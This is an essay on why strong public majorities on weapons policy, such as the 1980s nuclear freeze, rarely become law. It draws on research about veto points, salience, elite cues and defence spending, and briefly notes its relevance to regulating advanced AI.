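# Why strong public majorities on weapons rarely become policy, and what that predicts for AI

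## What it takes for a majority to become policy

In five polls in 1983, an average of about 72 percent of Americans supported a nuclear freeze, an agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About 20 percent opposed it. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Wittner, reports these averages and nearly the same result from six polls in 1982. The two governments never negotiated a freeze.

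Political scientists call a majority that loses in this way a frustrated majority. American majorities have lost on arms treaties and gun sales. The pattern is now relevant to artificial intelligence, because most people in recent polls want governments to slow or regulate the most advanced systems. Polls alone don't reliably predict what a government will do, and much of the research on public opinion examines what else is needed to predict it.

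Congruence between opinion and policy means that the government does what a majority says it wants, whatever the cause. Responsiveness means that a change in public opinion causes a change in policy. A president who signs a popular treaty because his generals want it produces congruence without responsiveness. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), which compared more than 500 opinion surveys with American decisions on four nuclear arms control initiatives between 1945 and 1980, used three tests to tell the two apart. First, opinion and policy have to correspond. Second, the timing has to fit. Third, documents have to show that officials knew what the public thought and took it into account, a test that few claims about the power of public opinion reach.

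Politicians who defy a current majority may also be responding to the opinion they expect voters to hold at the next election, after the policy has had its effects and the other party has attacked it. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, calls this "latent opinion," a term borrowed from the political scientist V. O. Key. In 1963, John F. Kennedy believed that voters would turn him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls at the time showed no deep public commitment to preventing that.

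### From a poll answer to a law

Before a majority's view can become American law, someone with power over the agenda has to take it up. In arms control that person is the president. Graham's test of whether a proposal had reached the agenda began with whether the president had made a decision about it. Elections, demonstrations and local ballot measures all put pressure on officials at this stage. A president or congressional leader who dislikes a proposal can respond by doing nothing, and then no one has to cast an unpopular vote.

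The next requirement is a written text. A survey question can describe a policy in one sentence, but a bill needs definitions, exemptions, penalties and money, and people who liked the sentence may disagree about those details. According to Graham, the public in the 1950s strongly supported a nuclear test ban that bound both superpowers but gave little support to a moratorium alone. Campaigners pressed for the moratorium, which hid the majority support for a binding ban.

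A bill goes to a committee, whose chair can decline to schedule it, and most bills in Congress end there. The House passes bills by simple majority. The Senate in practice needs 60 of its 100 members to close debate on most bills, so 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support. The president can veto a bill that passes both chambers, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each. A treaty bypasses the House but needs two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can defeat it when all 100 attend. A signed law or ratified treaty still depends on agencies to write the rules, on Congress to fund them and, for a treaty, on later presidents not to withdraw. State bills follow a similar course, ending with the governor, though some states also let voters pass laws directly.

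A veto point is any place where one person or body can stop a proposal. Supporters must get past every veto point, while opponents need to win at only one. This is a large part of status quo bias, the tendency of political systems to leave policy unchanged even when most people want change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a popular bill has a 70 percent chance at each of five veto points and that the chances are independent. It becomes law about 17 percent of the time (0.7 multiplied by itself five times). The true odds for a popular bill should be better, because real chances are not independent and the pressure that moves a committee chair also moves senators. Still, only one of Graham's four initiatives took full effect. All four reached the executive agenda, negotiators concluded three, and the United States ratified two.

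### Size, salience and intensity

Graham thought a majority's influence depended mainly on its size. On his scale, support below 50 percent rarely sways officials, and a popular president can defy a majority of 50 to 59 percent at some political risk. Support of 60 to 69 percent prevails even against powerful bureaucratic opponents. At 70 to 79 percent the political system acts as the public wishes, and at 80 percent or more public opinion overcomes all opposition.

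By Graham's scale, the nuclear freeze should have succeeded, and so should expanded background checks for gun buyers. *The U.S. Senate's failure to pass gun control legislation* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2013) points out that the checks failed in the Senate even though around 90 percent of citizens supported them. Graham partly explains the freeze's failure. The movement rose when Ronald Reagan took strategic arms control off the agenda and faded when he resumed talks with Moscow, so the public did get something. But this explanation weakens the scale, which then predicts only that a government will do something in the general direction of the majority. Graham also built the scale from four cases in a single field, one very different from gun policy.

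Few people choose a candidate because of any one issue. Salience is the weight people give an issue when they vote or judge a politician, whichever side they take. Intensity is how strongly they hold a view, shown by their willingness to vote, give money or campaign on it. In a hypothetical electorate, 70 percent of voters favour a rule, and 2 percent of those supporters will choose a candidate because of it, which is 1.4 percent of all voters. Another 10 percent oppose the rule, and 30 percent of those opponents will choose a candidate because of it, which is 3 percent of all voters. A candidate who backs the rule therefore gains at most 1.4 points and risks losing 3.

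Raising support does little for the candidate. If 90 percent favoured the rule and everything else stayed the same, the gain would be 1.8 points, still well short of 3. If support stayed at 70 percent but 5 percent of supporters voted on the issue, the gain would be 3.5 points and the rule would become the safer position. The break-even point is about 4.3 percent of supporters voting on the issue. An ordinary poll on the rule would not detect that shift. The calculation assumes that all these voters are open to switching, since the candidate loses no votes by alienating a single-issue voter who would never support the candidate's party.

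Hill (2022), in *Frustrated Majorities*, builds a theory on this logic. Candidates can be surer of winning people who care intensely, so they sometimes side with a smaller, more intense group. His model assumes away the usual alternative explanations to show that intensity and electoral competition alone can defeat a majority, but it doesn't show how often they do. Senators' behaviour offers better evidence. Bouton and colleagues found that senators closer to re-election were more likely to vote for the pro-gun side, and that only Democrats changed sides this way. *Guns, Environment, and Abortion* (2018) extends the argument to two more issues, with a model in which politicians follow their own preferences early in a term and the single-issue minority's preferences as the election nears. The size of the majority can't easily explain this timing, but money might, since senators also raise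 more of it before an election.

Elections also bundle issues together. Drutman, in *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, describes a case in which 80 percent of voters agree with one party on each issue, but 60 percent vote for the other. This can happen with five equal blocs of voters and three issues. Three of the blocs each disagree with the popular party on a different issue and vote on that issue alone. The popular party then has 80 percent support on every issue but wins only two of the five blocs.

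Salience is harder to measure than support. Researchers often use the most-important-problem question, which asks people to name the country's main problem in their own words. The answers give a rough ranking at best, since a person who names the economy may still choose a candidate based on gun policy. Graham also cites earlier doubts about whether the question captured either interest in foreign policy or attitudes towards it.

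### Why security policy may be different

Graham notes that international relations scholars have generally expected domestic pressures to matter less in military and nuclear strategy than in economic policy. One reason is secrecy. Many nuclear-armed states keep their policies deliberately vague, for instance about which threats would justify nuclear use, and the research institute Chatham House argues that too much vagueness shuts the public out of the discussion. Executive control is at least as important. A president can open talks, refuse them or move forces without a bill, so there may be no vote in Congress for a majority to win. On the use of force, the political scientist Maxey sees the problem more in leaders who "strategically misuse or bypass public consent" than in public opinion itself.

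Experts also have unusual authority in this field. Specialists in the executive branch ran the talks on SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty to limit long-range nuclear arms, and by Graham's account they ignored warnings from the government's own opinion analysts. Officials then promoted the treaty in the language of policy experts. The message reached experts, who supported the treaty, but support among the wider public fell. Allies also influence policy, though domestic voters do not elect them. A government that has promised to host or supply weapons cannot drop the promise without a quarrel with its partners. An arms control agreement also needs the adversary's consent.

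Whether a policy affects voters personally also matters. Few feel the effects of a weapons programme in their own lives, and Chatham House describes nuclear risk since the Cold War as abstract and distant for much of the public in Europe and the United States. The National Interest's *News Flash* (2011) reports a survey experiment by Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky in which the prospect of conscription reduced support for war. People seem to judge security policy differently when it might affect their own household.

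Public opinion still matters. The best-known argument that it doesn't, made by the political scientist Bernard Cohen in 1973, relied on interviews with foreign service officers and mid-level policy experts. Graham thought these were the wrong people to ask because public opinion has its main effect in the White House. He also found that Americans were highly aware of nuclear issues but knew few details. They were about twice as aware of nuclear weapons as of arms control talks and agreements, which makes it harder to turn fear of a weapon into votes for a treaty. Greater attention may not help arms control either. Chatham House observes that after Russia invaded Ukraine, public concern sometimes made people more favourable to having nuclear weapons.

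### Where opinions come from

Much of the research treats the majority as something politicians help to make, rather than as the fixed quantity assumed so far, which they heed or ignore. An elite cue is a statement by a party leader, official or expert that people use to form or change their own view. The standard account is John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. A Social Science Research Council page summarises its premises. People differ greatly in how much political news reaches them. They can resist a message only if they know enough about politics to see what is at stake in it. Few hold settled views on particular issues, so most people assemble their answers to pollsters from whatever comes to mind first.

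If the model is right, the best-informed partisans should divide most when leaders divide. In Zaller's main case, Vietnam, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war between 1964 and 1966, in line with the louder official message, while highly informed liberals turned against it as a fainter antiwar message reached them. Private reflection on the same events is unlikely to have moved the two groups in opposite directions. The federal deficit is a later example. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call it very important under George W. Bush, and Republicans were more likely to do so under Barack Obama. The gap was widest among the well informed.

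Adam Berinsky applied the idea to war in a 2007 study of the Second World War and the Iraq War. The study, summarised in Good Authority's *Public opinion dynamics during wartime*, found little sign that citizens weigh costs against benefits for themselves. Leaders of both parties supported the Second World War, and the public stayed with them through terrible losses. Party leaders disagreed over Iraq, and the public split along the same lines. MIT Political Science's *Research from Prof. Adam Berinsky's 2009 book In the Time of War* quotes Berinsky as acknowledging that major attacks such as Pearl Harbor and September 11 also affected support, which otherwise mostly followed partisan conflict at home.

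Other researchers think this understates how much people form their own views. Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy*, begin with the 2014 Gaza war, when leaders of both American parties backed Israel, as did a unanimous Senate. Yet 31 percent of Democrats called Israel's actions justified, compared with 65 percent of Republicans, and 47 percent of Democrats called them unjustified. *Elite Cues or Social Cues?*, from the Weatherhead Center, describes the five experiments Kertzer and Zeitzoff then ran on about 4,500 American adults. Participants read an invented news article about a foreign policy debate, which randomly varied which politicians supported the policy and what other survey respondents thought of it. Other respondents' views moved opinion consistently, while politicians' positions moved it on only some issues. People's existing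 attitudes to military force and American leadership abroad mattered more than either.

Reading one short article exposes people to much less elite influence than months of campaigning, so these experiments probably understate how much party leaders can sway opinion. They do show that people apply values they already hold to a new question. Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders take a position between the two camps in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (2017). They argue that the effect of a cue varies across international issues and depends partly on how far the public has already divided by party.

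Zaller still defends the model as an account of what people tell pollsters, but he now thinks the book neglected opinions that leaders cannot easily shape. He also takes seriously Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans adopt their leaders' positions and then give those positions little weight when they vote. If Lenz is right, opinions adopted from leaders may have low salience from the start.

### Three explanations and their rivals

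The three main explanations for a majority's defeat, which are low salience, elite cues and industry influence, predict different things. If low salience is the cause, the majority should win when a crisis or campaign leads enough supporters to choose candidates based on the issue, or when no intense group opposes them. If elite cues are the cause, a large majority may exist only because party leaders have not yet fought over the question. Support should then drop once one party's leaders oppose the proposal, and drop most among that party's attentive voters.

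Industry influences legislators through donations, lobbying and jobs in their districts. If this influence explains why majorities lose, legislators whose constituents hold the same views should vote differently depending on the money or factories involved. Zaller's revised account allows for this, because he now sees parties as coalitions of interest groups and activists who have little reason to offer a policy simply because voters want it. Hill replies that blaming special interests is incomplete, since a majority can also lose when its opponents care more about the issue. In practice the explanations overlap. A gun owners' association is both a lobby and an intense minority, and a company can pay for an advertisement that gives voters a cue.

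Several rival explanations don't depend on any of the three. Veto points can defeat a proposal that has high salience, friendly leaders and the support of 59 senators. An alliance commitment or a foreign government's refusal can stop a policy that everyone at home supports. Officials may also misread the public. Graham found that they usually mistook the views of politically active people for those of the general public. The majority may also be smaller than it looks, because someone who tells a pollster that both superpowers should stop building nuclear weapons has not said what the United States should do if only one of them is willing.

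## How often majorities get their way on defence and foreign policy

American policy matches majority opinion more often than the fate of the nuclear freeze suggests. In *Consistency between Public Preferences and National Policy Decisions*, Monroe (1979) compared what majorities told pollsters from 1960 onwards with what the federal government then did. Policy matched majority opinion in about two thirds of cases, and more often on foreign issues than on domestic ones. Monroe later repeated the study for 1980 to 1993 with more than 500 questions, and the overall rate fell to 55 percent.

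A government that set policy by tossing a coin would agree with the majority on half of all yes-or-no questions, so 55 percent is a weak result and two thirds is a moderate one. *Responding to whom?*, an experimental study of how politicians respond to lobbyists and the public, cites research that found similar rates of agreement elsewhere, about half in American states and 63 percent in Europe. In Monroe's data, agreement was more common when the majority wanted to keep existing policy than when it wanted a change, as one would expect in a system with so many veto points.

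Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, studied changes in opinion instead of its level. They identified 357 significant shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 and checked whether policy then moved the same way. Policy didn't move at all in about a third of the cases. When it did move, it went in the public's direction about two thirds of the time, and most often after large, lasting shifts on salient issues. They concluded that opinion was often a proximate cause of policy and affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against assuming that American government is responsive in general.

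All of these rates are probably too high as estimates for policy as a whole. Pollsters ask about issues already in the news, where politicians have most reason to care what voters think. *Polling and Democracy* (Newport, Shapiro and colleagues, 2013), a review for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, points out that some important issues have no polls, so there is no way to judge whether the government responded.

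### Popular proposals for change

The political scientist Martin Gilens built the data set that comes closest to measuring how often strong majorities get their way. He collected survey questions about proposed changes to national policy and recorded whether each change happened within four years. In 2014, he and Benjamin Page published an article using these data, covering 1,779 proposals from 1981 to 2002. The Journalist's Resource summarises the article in *The influence of elites, interest groups and average voters on American politics*. Changes favoured by a narrow majority happened about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 43 percent for changes favoured by 80 percent of the public.

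Very large majorities get their way more often than narrow ones, but still less than half the time. This figure is the most useful one for the cases in later sections, although it covers all national policy, not only weapons.

Gilens and Page's article became famous for a different result, its estimate of how much influence average citizens, affluent people (those at the 90th percentile of income) and interest groups each had once the views of the others were held constant. A proposal had roughly a 30 percent chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens supported it. Support among the affluent raised its chance from about 18 to 45 percent, and support from interest groups raised it from 16 to 47 percent. Gilens and Page inferred that ordinary citizens get what they want mostly when richer people want it too. Newport and colleagues note an exception that Gilens had found in earlier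 work. Policy on Social Security, Medicare and similar programmes followed the views of the poor and the middle class more closely, probably because labour unions and the main lobby for retired people sided with them.

Critics have focused on how rarely middle-income and rich Americans disagree. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the same proposals in 2017 and found that majorities of the two groups took the same side on about nine in ten. On the rest, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. That is a much smaller advantage for the rich than the 2014 article suggests. When two groups' opinions are this similar, it is hard to estimate each group's separate influence with a statistical model.

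Research on change over time also tends to find that opinion moves in parallel across income groups and that policy follows all of them about equally. Newport and colleagues suggest that this can be reconciled with Gilens's findings, because policy can move in the direction everyone wants while staying closer to the level the affluent prefer. This dispute doesn't affect the 43 percent figure, which is simply the share of popular proposals that succeeded.

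### Why agreement does not prove influence

A government can agree with its public without having listened to it, so a correlation between opinion and law doesn't prove that the public was in charge. In the 1950s, for example, American states with less tolerant publics tended to pass harsher laws against communists. But the political scientist James Gibson also had a survey of community leaders from the same years, which suggested that the leaders' intolerance was the main force behind the laws. According to Newport and colleagues, the leaders had very likely influenced the public as well.

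Monroe found that policy matches majority opinion more often in foreign policy than in other areas, although researchers generally expect governments to respond less to the public in this field. Both can be true if many people take their view of a distant problem from the president, or approve of what the government is already doing. A high rate of agreement would then show how well presidents lead opinion.

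Page and Jacobs, in *A Disconnect Between Foreign Policymakers and the Public?*, compared the answers that ordinary Americans and officials in the administration, the House and the Senate gave to 1,153 identical questions. The questions came from eight pairs of surveys that the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations ran between 1974 and 2002. On 73 percent of them, the share of officials who took a given position differed from the public's share by at least 10 percentage points. In more than half of those cases the gap was at least 20 points, and it didn't shrink over the three decades.

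The surveys averaged about 78 officials each, so some of these gaps are due to chance. But if officials and the public had held identical views, chance would have produced a 10-point gap on fewer than one question in ten, so it can't explain most of the 73 percent. By a stricter test, a majority of officials opposed a majority of the public on 26 percent of questions, ranging from 20 percent in 1986 to 31 percent in 1998. Page and Jacobs call this rate "rather sobering" because the questions included war and peace. It also means that officials and the public were on the same side about three quarters of the time, which is not far from Monroe's rate for actual decisions.

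Jacobs and Page then tried to find out whose views officials share when elites and the public differ. In *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (2005), they objected that earlier studies had usually examined one possible influence at a time. If a study looks only at the public, the public gets credit for every position it shares with business. They used three decades of surveys of the public, business leaders, experts, labour leaders and officials. For each question, they tried to predict the officials' position from the positions of the other four groups together. Each group's coefficient estimates how much officials' views move with that group's views while the others stay fixed. They also ran versions that used earlier opinions to predict later official views.

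Officials' views were most strongly and consistently associated with those of internationally oriented business leaders, followed by those of experts. The association with labour's views was smaller but still significant, and the association with the general public's views was considerably weaker, except under particular conditions. This ranking was broadly the same for economic, military and diplomatic questions, though it varied somewhat between the House, the Senate and the executive branch.

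There are reasons not to read this as a measure of power. It predicts what officials told an interviewer, not what policies they adopted. Business leaders, experts and officials also tend to have similar educations and follow the same news, so their views could move together without any group influencing another. Jacobs and Page acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that experts may be following business. The time lag helps a little, but the surveys were four years apart, long enough for all the groups to react to the same events.

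Another limitation is that most of the officials who took part were members of Congress and middle-ranking civil servants, with few from the top of the White House or the Pentagon. Graham had made much the same objection to Cohen's interviews. The study makes it hard to believe that ordinary opinion routinely guides the people who run foreign policy from day to day, but it doesn't show how a president behaves when an issue becomes important in an election.

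### Opinion and the defence budget

The best evidence that public opinion affects defence policy comes from budgets. For decades pollsters have asked Americans whether the government should spend more or less on defence. The share who wanted more minus the share who wanted less was -39 percentage points in 1970, during the Vietnam War. It turned positive in 1977, reached +47 in 1980 and was back to -5 in 1982. Real defence spending followed with a delay. It fell every year from 1969 to 1976, began to grow in 1977, grew fastest in 1982, at 8.4 percent, and shrank again in 1988 and 1989.

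Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, compared district opinion on defence spending with the budgets that House members preferred for fiscal year 1982, the first full year of the Reagan buildup. A 1980 election survey had asked people in 108 House districts to place themselves on a seven-point scale, from greatly decreasing defence spending to greatly increasing it. In 107 of the districts, the average answer favoured an increase. Bartels used three House votes in late 1981 to estimate each representative's preferred budget. He controlled for the representative's party, the state's tax payments and defence income, and how well Reagan had done in the district.

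Each one-point difference on the opinion scale was associated with a difference of almost $13 billion in a representative's preferred budget. National opinion was 1.235 points above "no change." Multiplying the two gives just under $16 billion, and the actual real increase over the previous year was $16.3 billion. Seats changing party accounted for only about $0.3 billion.

Representatives in safe seats were nearly as responsive as those who had barely won. If fear of defeat were the main reason politicians follow opinion, those in marginal seats should have been much more responsive. Bartels suggested that some representatives felt a duty to respond, or that they had drawn the same conclusions as their voters from the same events. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan a month later. If these events would have led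 representatives to want a bigger budget regardless of public opinion, part of the $16 billion reflects congruence rather than responsiveness.

The $16 billion figure is also imprecise. Even if the model is right, the standard error Bartels reports means the true effect could be anywhere from about $2 billion to $30 billion. The model also extrapolates from differences between districts to the whole country, which may not work. But Bartels thought $16 billion was a lower bound, because Congress had already raised the 1981 budget in response to the same public mood.

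Conditions in 1980 were unusually favourable to the majority. About a third of Americans named defence or foreign policy as the country's most important problem. More people could correctly say where Carter and Reagan stood on defence spending than on any other issue, and by one estimate the issue accounted for 7.6 points of Reagan's winning margin. The new president and the Senate both agreed with the majority. Bartels noted that shifts in opinion as large and salient as this are rare.

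### The public as a thermostat

By late 1981, when the House voted on that budget, public support for higher defence spending was already collapsing. Wlezien's thermostatic model offers a simpler explanation than a fickle public. Most people have no particular budget in mind, so a pollster can only ask whether they want more or less spending than they are getting. Their answer depends on the gap between the spending they would prefer and current spending. If the public would like a budget of 100 and the government spends 90, polls will show demand for more. If Congress then raises spending to 105, polls will show demand for less, although nobody has changed their mind about the right amount.

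The model predicts that public demand for more spending leads to more spending, which then reduces the demand. *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) found support for both predictions in American defence budgets between 1973 and 1994. When more people said the government spent too little on defence, Congress appropriated more for the following year, and the number asking for more fell as appropriations rose. At the same level of public demand, the yearly change in appropriations was about $11 billion higher, in 1987 dollars, under Republican presidents than under Democrats. The party balance in Congress made no detectable difference.

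Wlezien also tested whether the government follows opinion more closely when an issue is salient, as the low-salience explanation for frustrated majorities implies. He measured salience by the share of survey respondents who named defence as the most important problem. Adding this measure to the model of appropriations did not improve the predictions.

But the measure may be flawed. Wlezien found that two indicators, the state of the economy and how much Americans disliked Russia, explained about 60 percent of the variation in most-important-problem answers about defence. He used the remaining variation as a rough measure of importance. With this measure, appropriations seemed to follow opinion more closely when defence mattered more, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. The test is too weak to confirm or reject the salience explanation, but it is a reason for caution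 about any later case that relies on most-important-problem answers alone.

### Do officials make the opinion they follow?

All this evidence has a weakness. If presidents and defence secretaries persuade the public to want more weapons and then buy them, spending will follow the polls even though the public had little say.

Officials have the means to shape public opinion. They control much of what people outside government can learn about an adversary's forces, and this was especially true of the Soviet Union. They can form a new view, persuade journalists of it, and wait for the polls to change. Richard Stubbing, a defence analyst at the Office of Management and Budget, described in 1986 how the executive branch also padded its budget requests with what insiders called "cut insurance." Congress could then cut the padding and take credit with voters, while the armed forces kept the programmes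 they most wanted. A yearly cut that seems to respond to public opinion may therefore be one that both sides had planned.

Statistical tests of whether opinion leads spending or follows it give a partial answer. One common method is to test whether past opinion helps to predict spending beyond what past spending already predicts, and then to run the test in reverse. For 1965 to 1989, the evidence that opinion came first is suggestive (chance alone would produce a result this strong about 8 percent of the time), and the evidence that spending came first is weaker (15 percent). Poll results from the previous four years can account for 89 percent of the variation in spending growth, but that calculation fits eight predictors to only 21 years of data. Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett reported in 1992 that opinion still predicted military spending after they controlled for Soviet spending and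 the federal deficit. They looked for signs that the government was systematically manipulating opinion and found none.

These methods can show which came first but not why people changed their minds, and a speech that moves opinion this year and the budget next year would look the same as a spontaneous change. The stronger evidence against manipulation is that officials often failed at it. The balance of opinion on defence spending fell by about 45 points between 1981 and 1982, while the Reagan administration was pressing for more spending. In 1987 Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, was still complaining that the Soviet Union could develop weapons faster because public opinion didn't limit its funding. Graham likewise found no evidence that attitudes to arms control spread from elites to the attentive public and then to everyone else. He thought most people reacted directly to events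 as the media reported them. Officials can probably push opinion in the direction it is already going, but they have much less success holding it in place when events or a large budget increase move it the other way.

### Does a bigger majority win?

Graham's scale is the clearest attempt to define how large a majority must be to get its way. He named each level of support and described how it affects both the government and opposing politicians.

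| Share in favour | Graham's term | What he expected to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 percent | Plurality | It rarely influences decisions |
| 50 to 59 percent | Majority | A popular president can defy it, but gives opponents an opening for a counter-attack |
| 60 to 69 percent | Consensus | It influences policy even against powerful bureaucracies |
| 70 to 79 percent | Preponderant | The government acts on it, and opponents avoid challenging the decision |
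| 80 percent or more | Virtually unanimous | It dominates the whole political system and sweeps opposition away |

The top of Graham's scale is very hard to reconcile with Gilens's data, in which proposals with 80 percent support failed more often than they passed. Part of the difference comes from the choice of cases. All four of Graham's arms control initiatives had reached the president's agenda, while Gilens counted any proposed change that a pollster had asked about, including many that no president or committee chair ever took up. The scale may better describe what happens after a president has committed to a negotiation. That is a narrower claim than Graham's, since he argued that opinion also affects what gets on the agenda.

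He also said the public's influence depends on how well the competing activists understand public opinion and how skilfully they communicate. Both factors are plausible, but they make the scale harder to test, because one can always blame a popular proposal's failure on poor communication by its supporters. To test the scale fairly, one has to check whether support at a given level usually produces the result in the table, without excusing the failures.

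Majorities can influence a defence budget more easily than they can win a treaty or a ban. Congress has to pass a defence appropriation every year, so supporters of the majority's view don't need to force the subject onto the agenda. Politicians can also give the majority part of what it wants by raising or lowering the amount a little. A proposed treaty or new restriction usually has to pass whole, and its opponents win if nothing happens. "Rarely" is therefore too strong a description of public influence over defence in general. Policy usually moves in the majority's direction, at least for a while, when most people want more or less of something the government already does, but even 80 percent support for a specific new rule has given it slightly less than an even chance of being adopted.

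## The nuclear freeze and the European missile protests, 1979 to 1987

The nuclear freeze was a new rule of this kind, and Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, designed it to win a majority. In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons unilaterally. That December, Forsberg told an annual gathering of these groups that most Americans would side with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop as well. The goal, she later told Time, "had to be simple, effective and bilateral."

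Randall Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" came out in April 1980. According to Wittner, Forsberg and a colleague planned a four-year campaign that would win over peace groups first, then major interest groups, then middle America, and only then enter electoral politics. Without waiting for this, supporters in western Massachusetts put a freeze measure on the November 1980 ballot. It won in 59 of 62 towns on the day Ronald Reagan won the presidency.

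The movement then grew, partly because Reagan began a large nuclear buildup, delayed arms talks and said in October 1981 that a limited nuclear war was possible. Even before that remark, 47 percent of Americans told Gallup that a nuclear confrontation with the Soviet Union was likely within ten years (Santese 2023, *The SDI*). In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On 12 June, nearly a million people rallied in New York in what was then the country's largest political demonstration.

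About a third of the American electorate could vote on freeze measures that autumn. The measures passed in nine of ten states (all but Arizona), the District of Columbia, and 34 of 37 cities and counties. By the campaign's own count, the vote was 11.6 million to 7.9 million, or about 60 percent in favour, well below the 72 percent that polls were finding. The gap could have more than one cause, since the places that voted were not a random sample of the country and Reagan had spent months campaigning against the freeze.

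None of these measures bound the president. In California, for example, voters had their governor write to him.

### The freeze in Congress

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution on 10 March 1982, and allies introduced the same text in the House. The resolution, which was also non-binding, urged the two superpowers to "decide when and how to achieve" a mutual, verifiable freeze and then to negotiate reductions. Reagan rejected it and endorsed a rival resolution that called for a freeze only after both sides had cut their forces to equal levels. This allowed members of Congress to vote for something called a freeze without supporting Forsberg's proposal.

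On 5 August 1982 the House chose the administration's version of the freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202, after extensive White House pressure, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*. Freeze supporters claimed a net gain of 20 to 30 House seats in the November elections. The claim is hard to check because the economy was the campaign's most discussed issue, as The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* noted a few days before the election.

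The new House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149. Opponents had spent weeks attaching amendments, including one that would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time, and both sides claimed victory. The Republican-controlled Senate voted 58 to 40 on 31 October to set aside a freeze amendment. Senators who had opposed the freeze then had an alternative to support, called the build-down, which in its first form required retiring two old warheads for every new one. The Senate voted 84 to 13 to keep it under consideration, on the understanding that its sponsors would withdraw it.

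In December 1983 the campaign asked Congress for a binding measure that would cut off funding for warhead tests and new ballistic missiles for as long as the Soviet Union stopped them too. Some members had voted for both the freeze resolution and the MX, a new long-range missile. They could not support both the new measure and the MX, and the freeze lost supporters in Congress. Much of its earlier support there had depended on the resolution having no practical effect.

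Congress did restrain one weapon, the MX missile. In December 1982 it withheld money for the first five. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history and credited the freeze movement. But Congress was only holding the money until the administration produced an adequate plan for basing the missiles, and doubts about basing could have delayed the MX even without the freeze movement.

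Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev called for a freeze in May 1982, and the Soviet government formally proposed one at the United Nations in October 1983, so Soviet refusal can't explain these defeats. The United States never negotiated a freeze, so nobody found out whether the Soviets would have accepted the inspections that an agreement might have needed.

### What the majority had agreed to

The 72 percent figure is an average, and individual polls varied. An AP/NBC poll in April 1982 found 74 percent for a bilateral, verifiable freeze and 18 percent against. A Newsweek poll a month earlier found 60 percent in favour. A history textbook from Macmillan gives 57 percent for an "immediate" freeze in 1982, without naming the pollster or the exact question. "Immediate" may put off people who want time for negotiation, while "verifiable" addresses one of the main objections to a freeze. But these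 polls differ in more than one word, so the 17-point range does not measure the effect of either word.

Americans supported a freeze on two conditions. It could not leave the United States weaker than the Soviet Union, and it could not rely on the Soviets to police themselves. For two decades, Americans had opposed any agreement that failed either condition, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982). Heritage was campaigning against the freeze, but less partisan sources agree on the first condition. *The Polls*, a review of American attitudes to the Soviet Union, reports that the public was firmly committed to military superiority and believed in the late 1970s that the United States had already fallen behind. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* sums up what Americans wanted from foreign policy as "peace and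 strength."

The two sides disagreed about these conditions. Forsberg thought the superpowers were roughly equal and that each could check on the other with the monitoring systems it already had. Reagan said the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority," which a freeze would preserve. Critics added that nobody could verify a halt in production without inspectors on the ground, which the Soviet government had always resisted. Someone who accepted these objections could tell a pollster that they favoured a verifiable freeze between equals and, without contradicting themselves, oppose the freeze that Kennedy and Hatfield proposed.

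The proposal was also vague. The National Academies found no authoritative, detailed statement of its terms. Forsberg's own version covered the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, allowed submarines to be replaced one for one, and offered several ways to handle aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. Few of the people who supported the freeze in polls can have had views on these details.

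Still, majority support for the freeze held up better than the elite-cue explanation predicts. If people simply follow their party's leaders, Republican support should have fallen as Reagan attacked the freeze from March 1982 onwards. Yet average support barely changed between 1982 and 1983. Gains among Democrats may have offset losses among Republicans, but Reagan clearly didn't turn the country as a whole against the freeze. His popularity seemed to be declining by March 1983, as Santese notes, and that may have made him less persuasive.

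### Reagan's response

David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that many of his colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of Reagan's defence plans. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that officials feared losing congressional votes for new weapons and perhaps votes in the 1984 election. McFarlane chaired a group from the CIA, the Defense and State Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the US Information Agency, and told its members to travel the country speaking against the freeze.

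Santese's archival work shows that the group also wanted to persuade frightened people that Reagan shared their fear and had a better answer to it. In April 1982, a month after the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In May he proposed talks on cutting long-range weapons, and they opened in June. In Santese's account, public pressure forced him to make this offer before he had finished the buildup he considered a precondition for negotiating.

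In November 1982 Reagan also said that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate the freeze movement, citing two Reader's Digest articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence of Soviet direction or manipulation, and a declassified FBI report later supported his account. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, Forsberg pointed out that Reagan had alleged only an attempt to infiltrate the movement.

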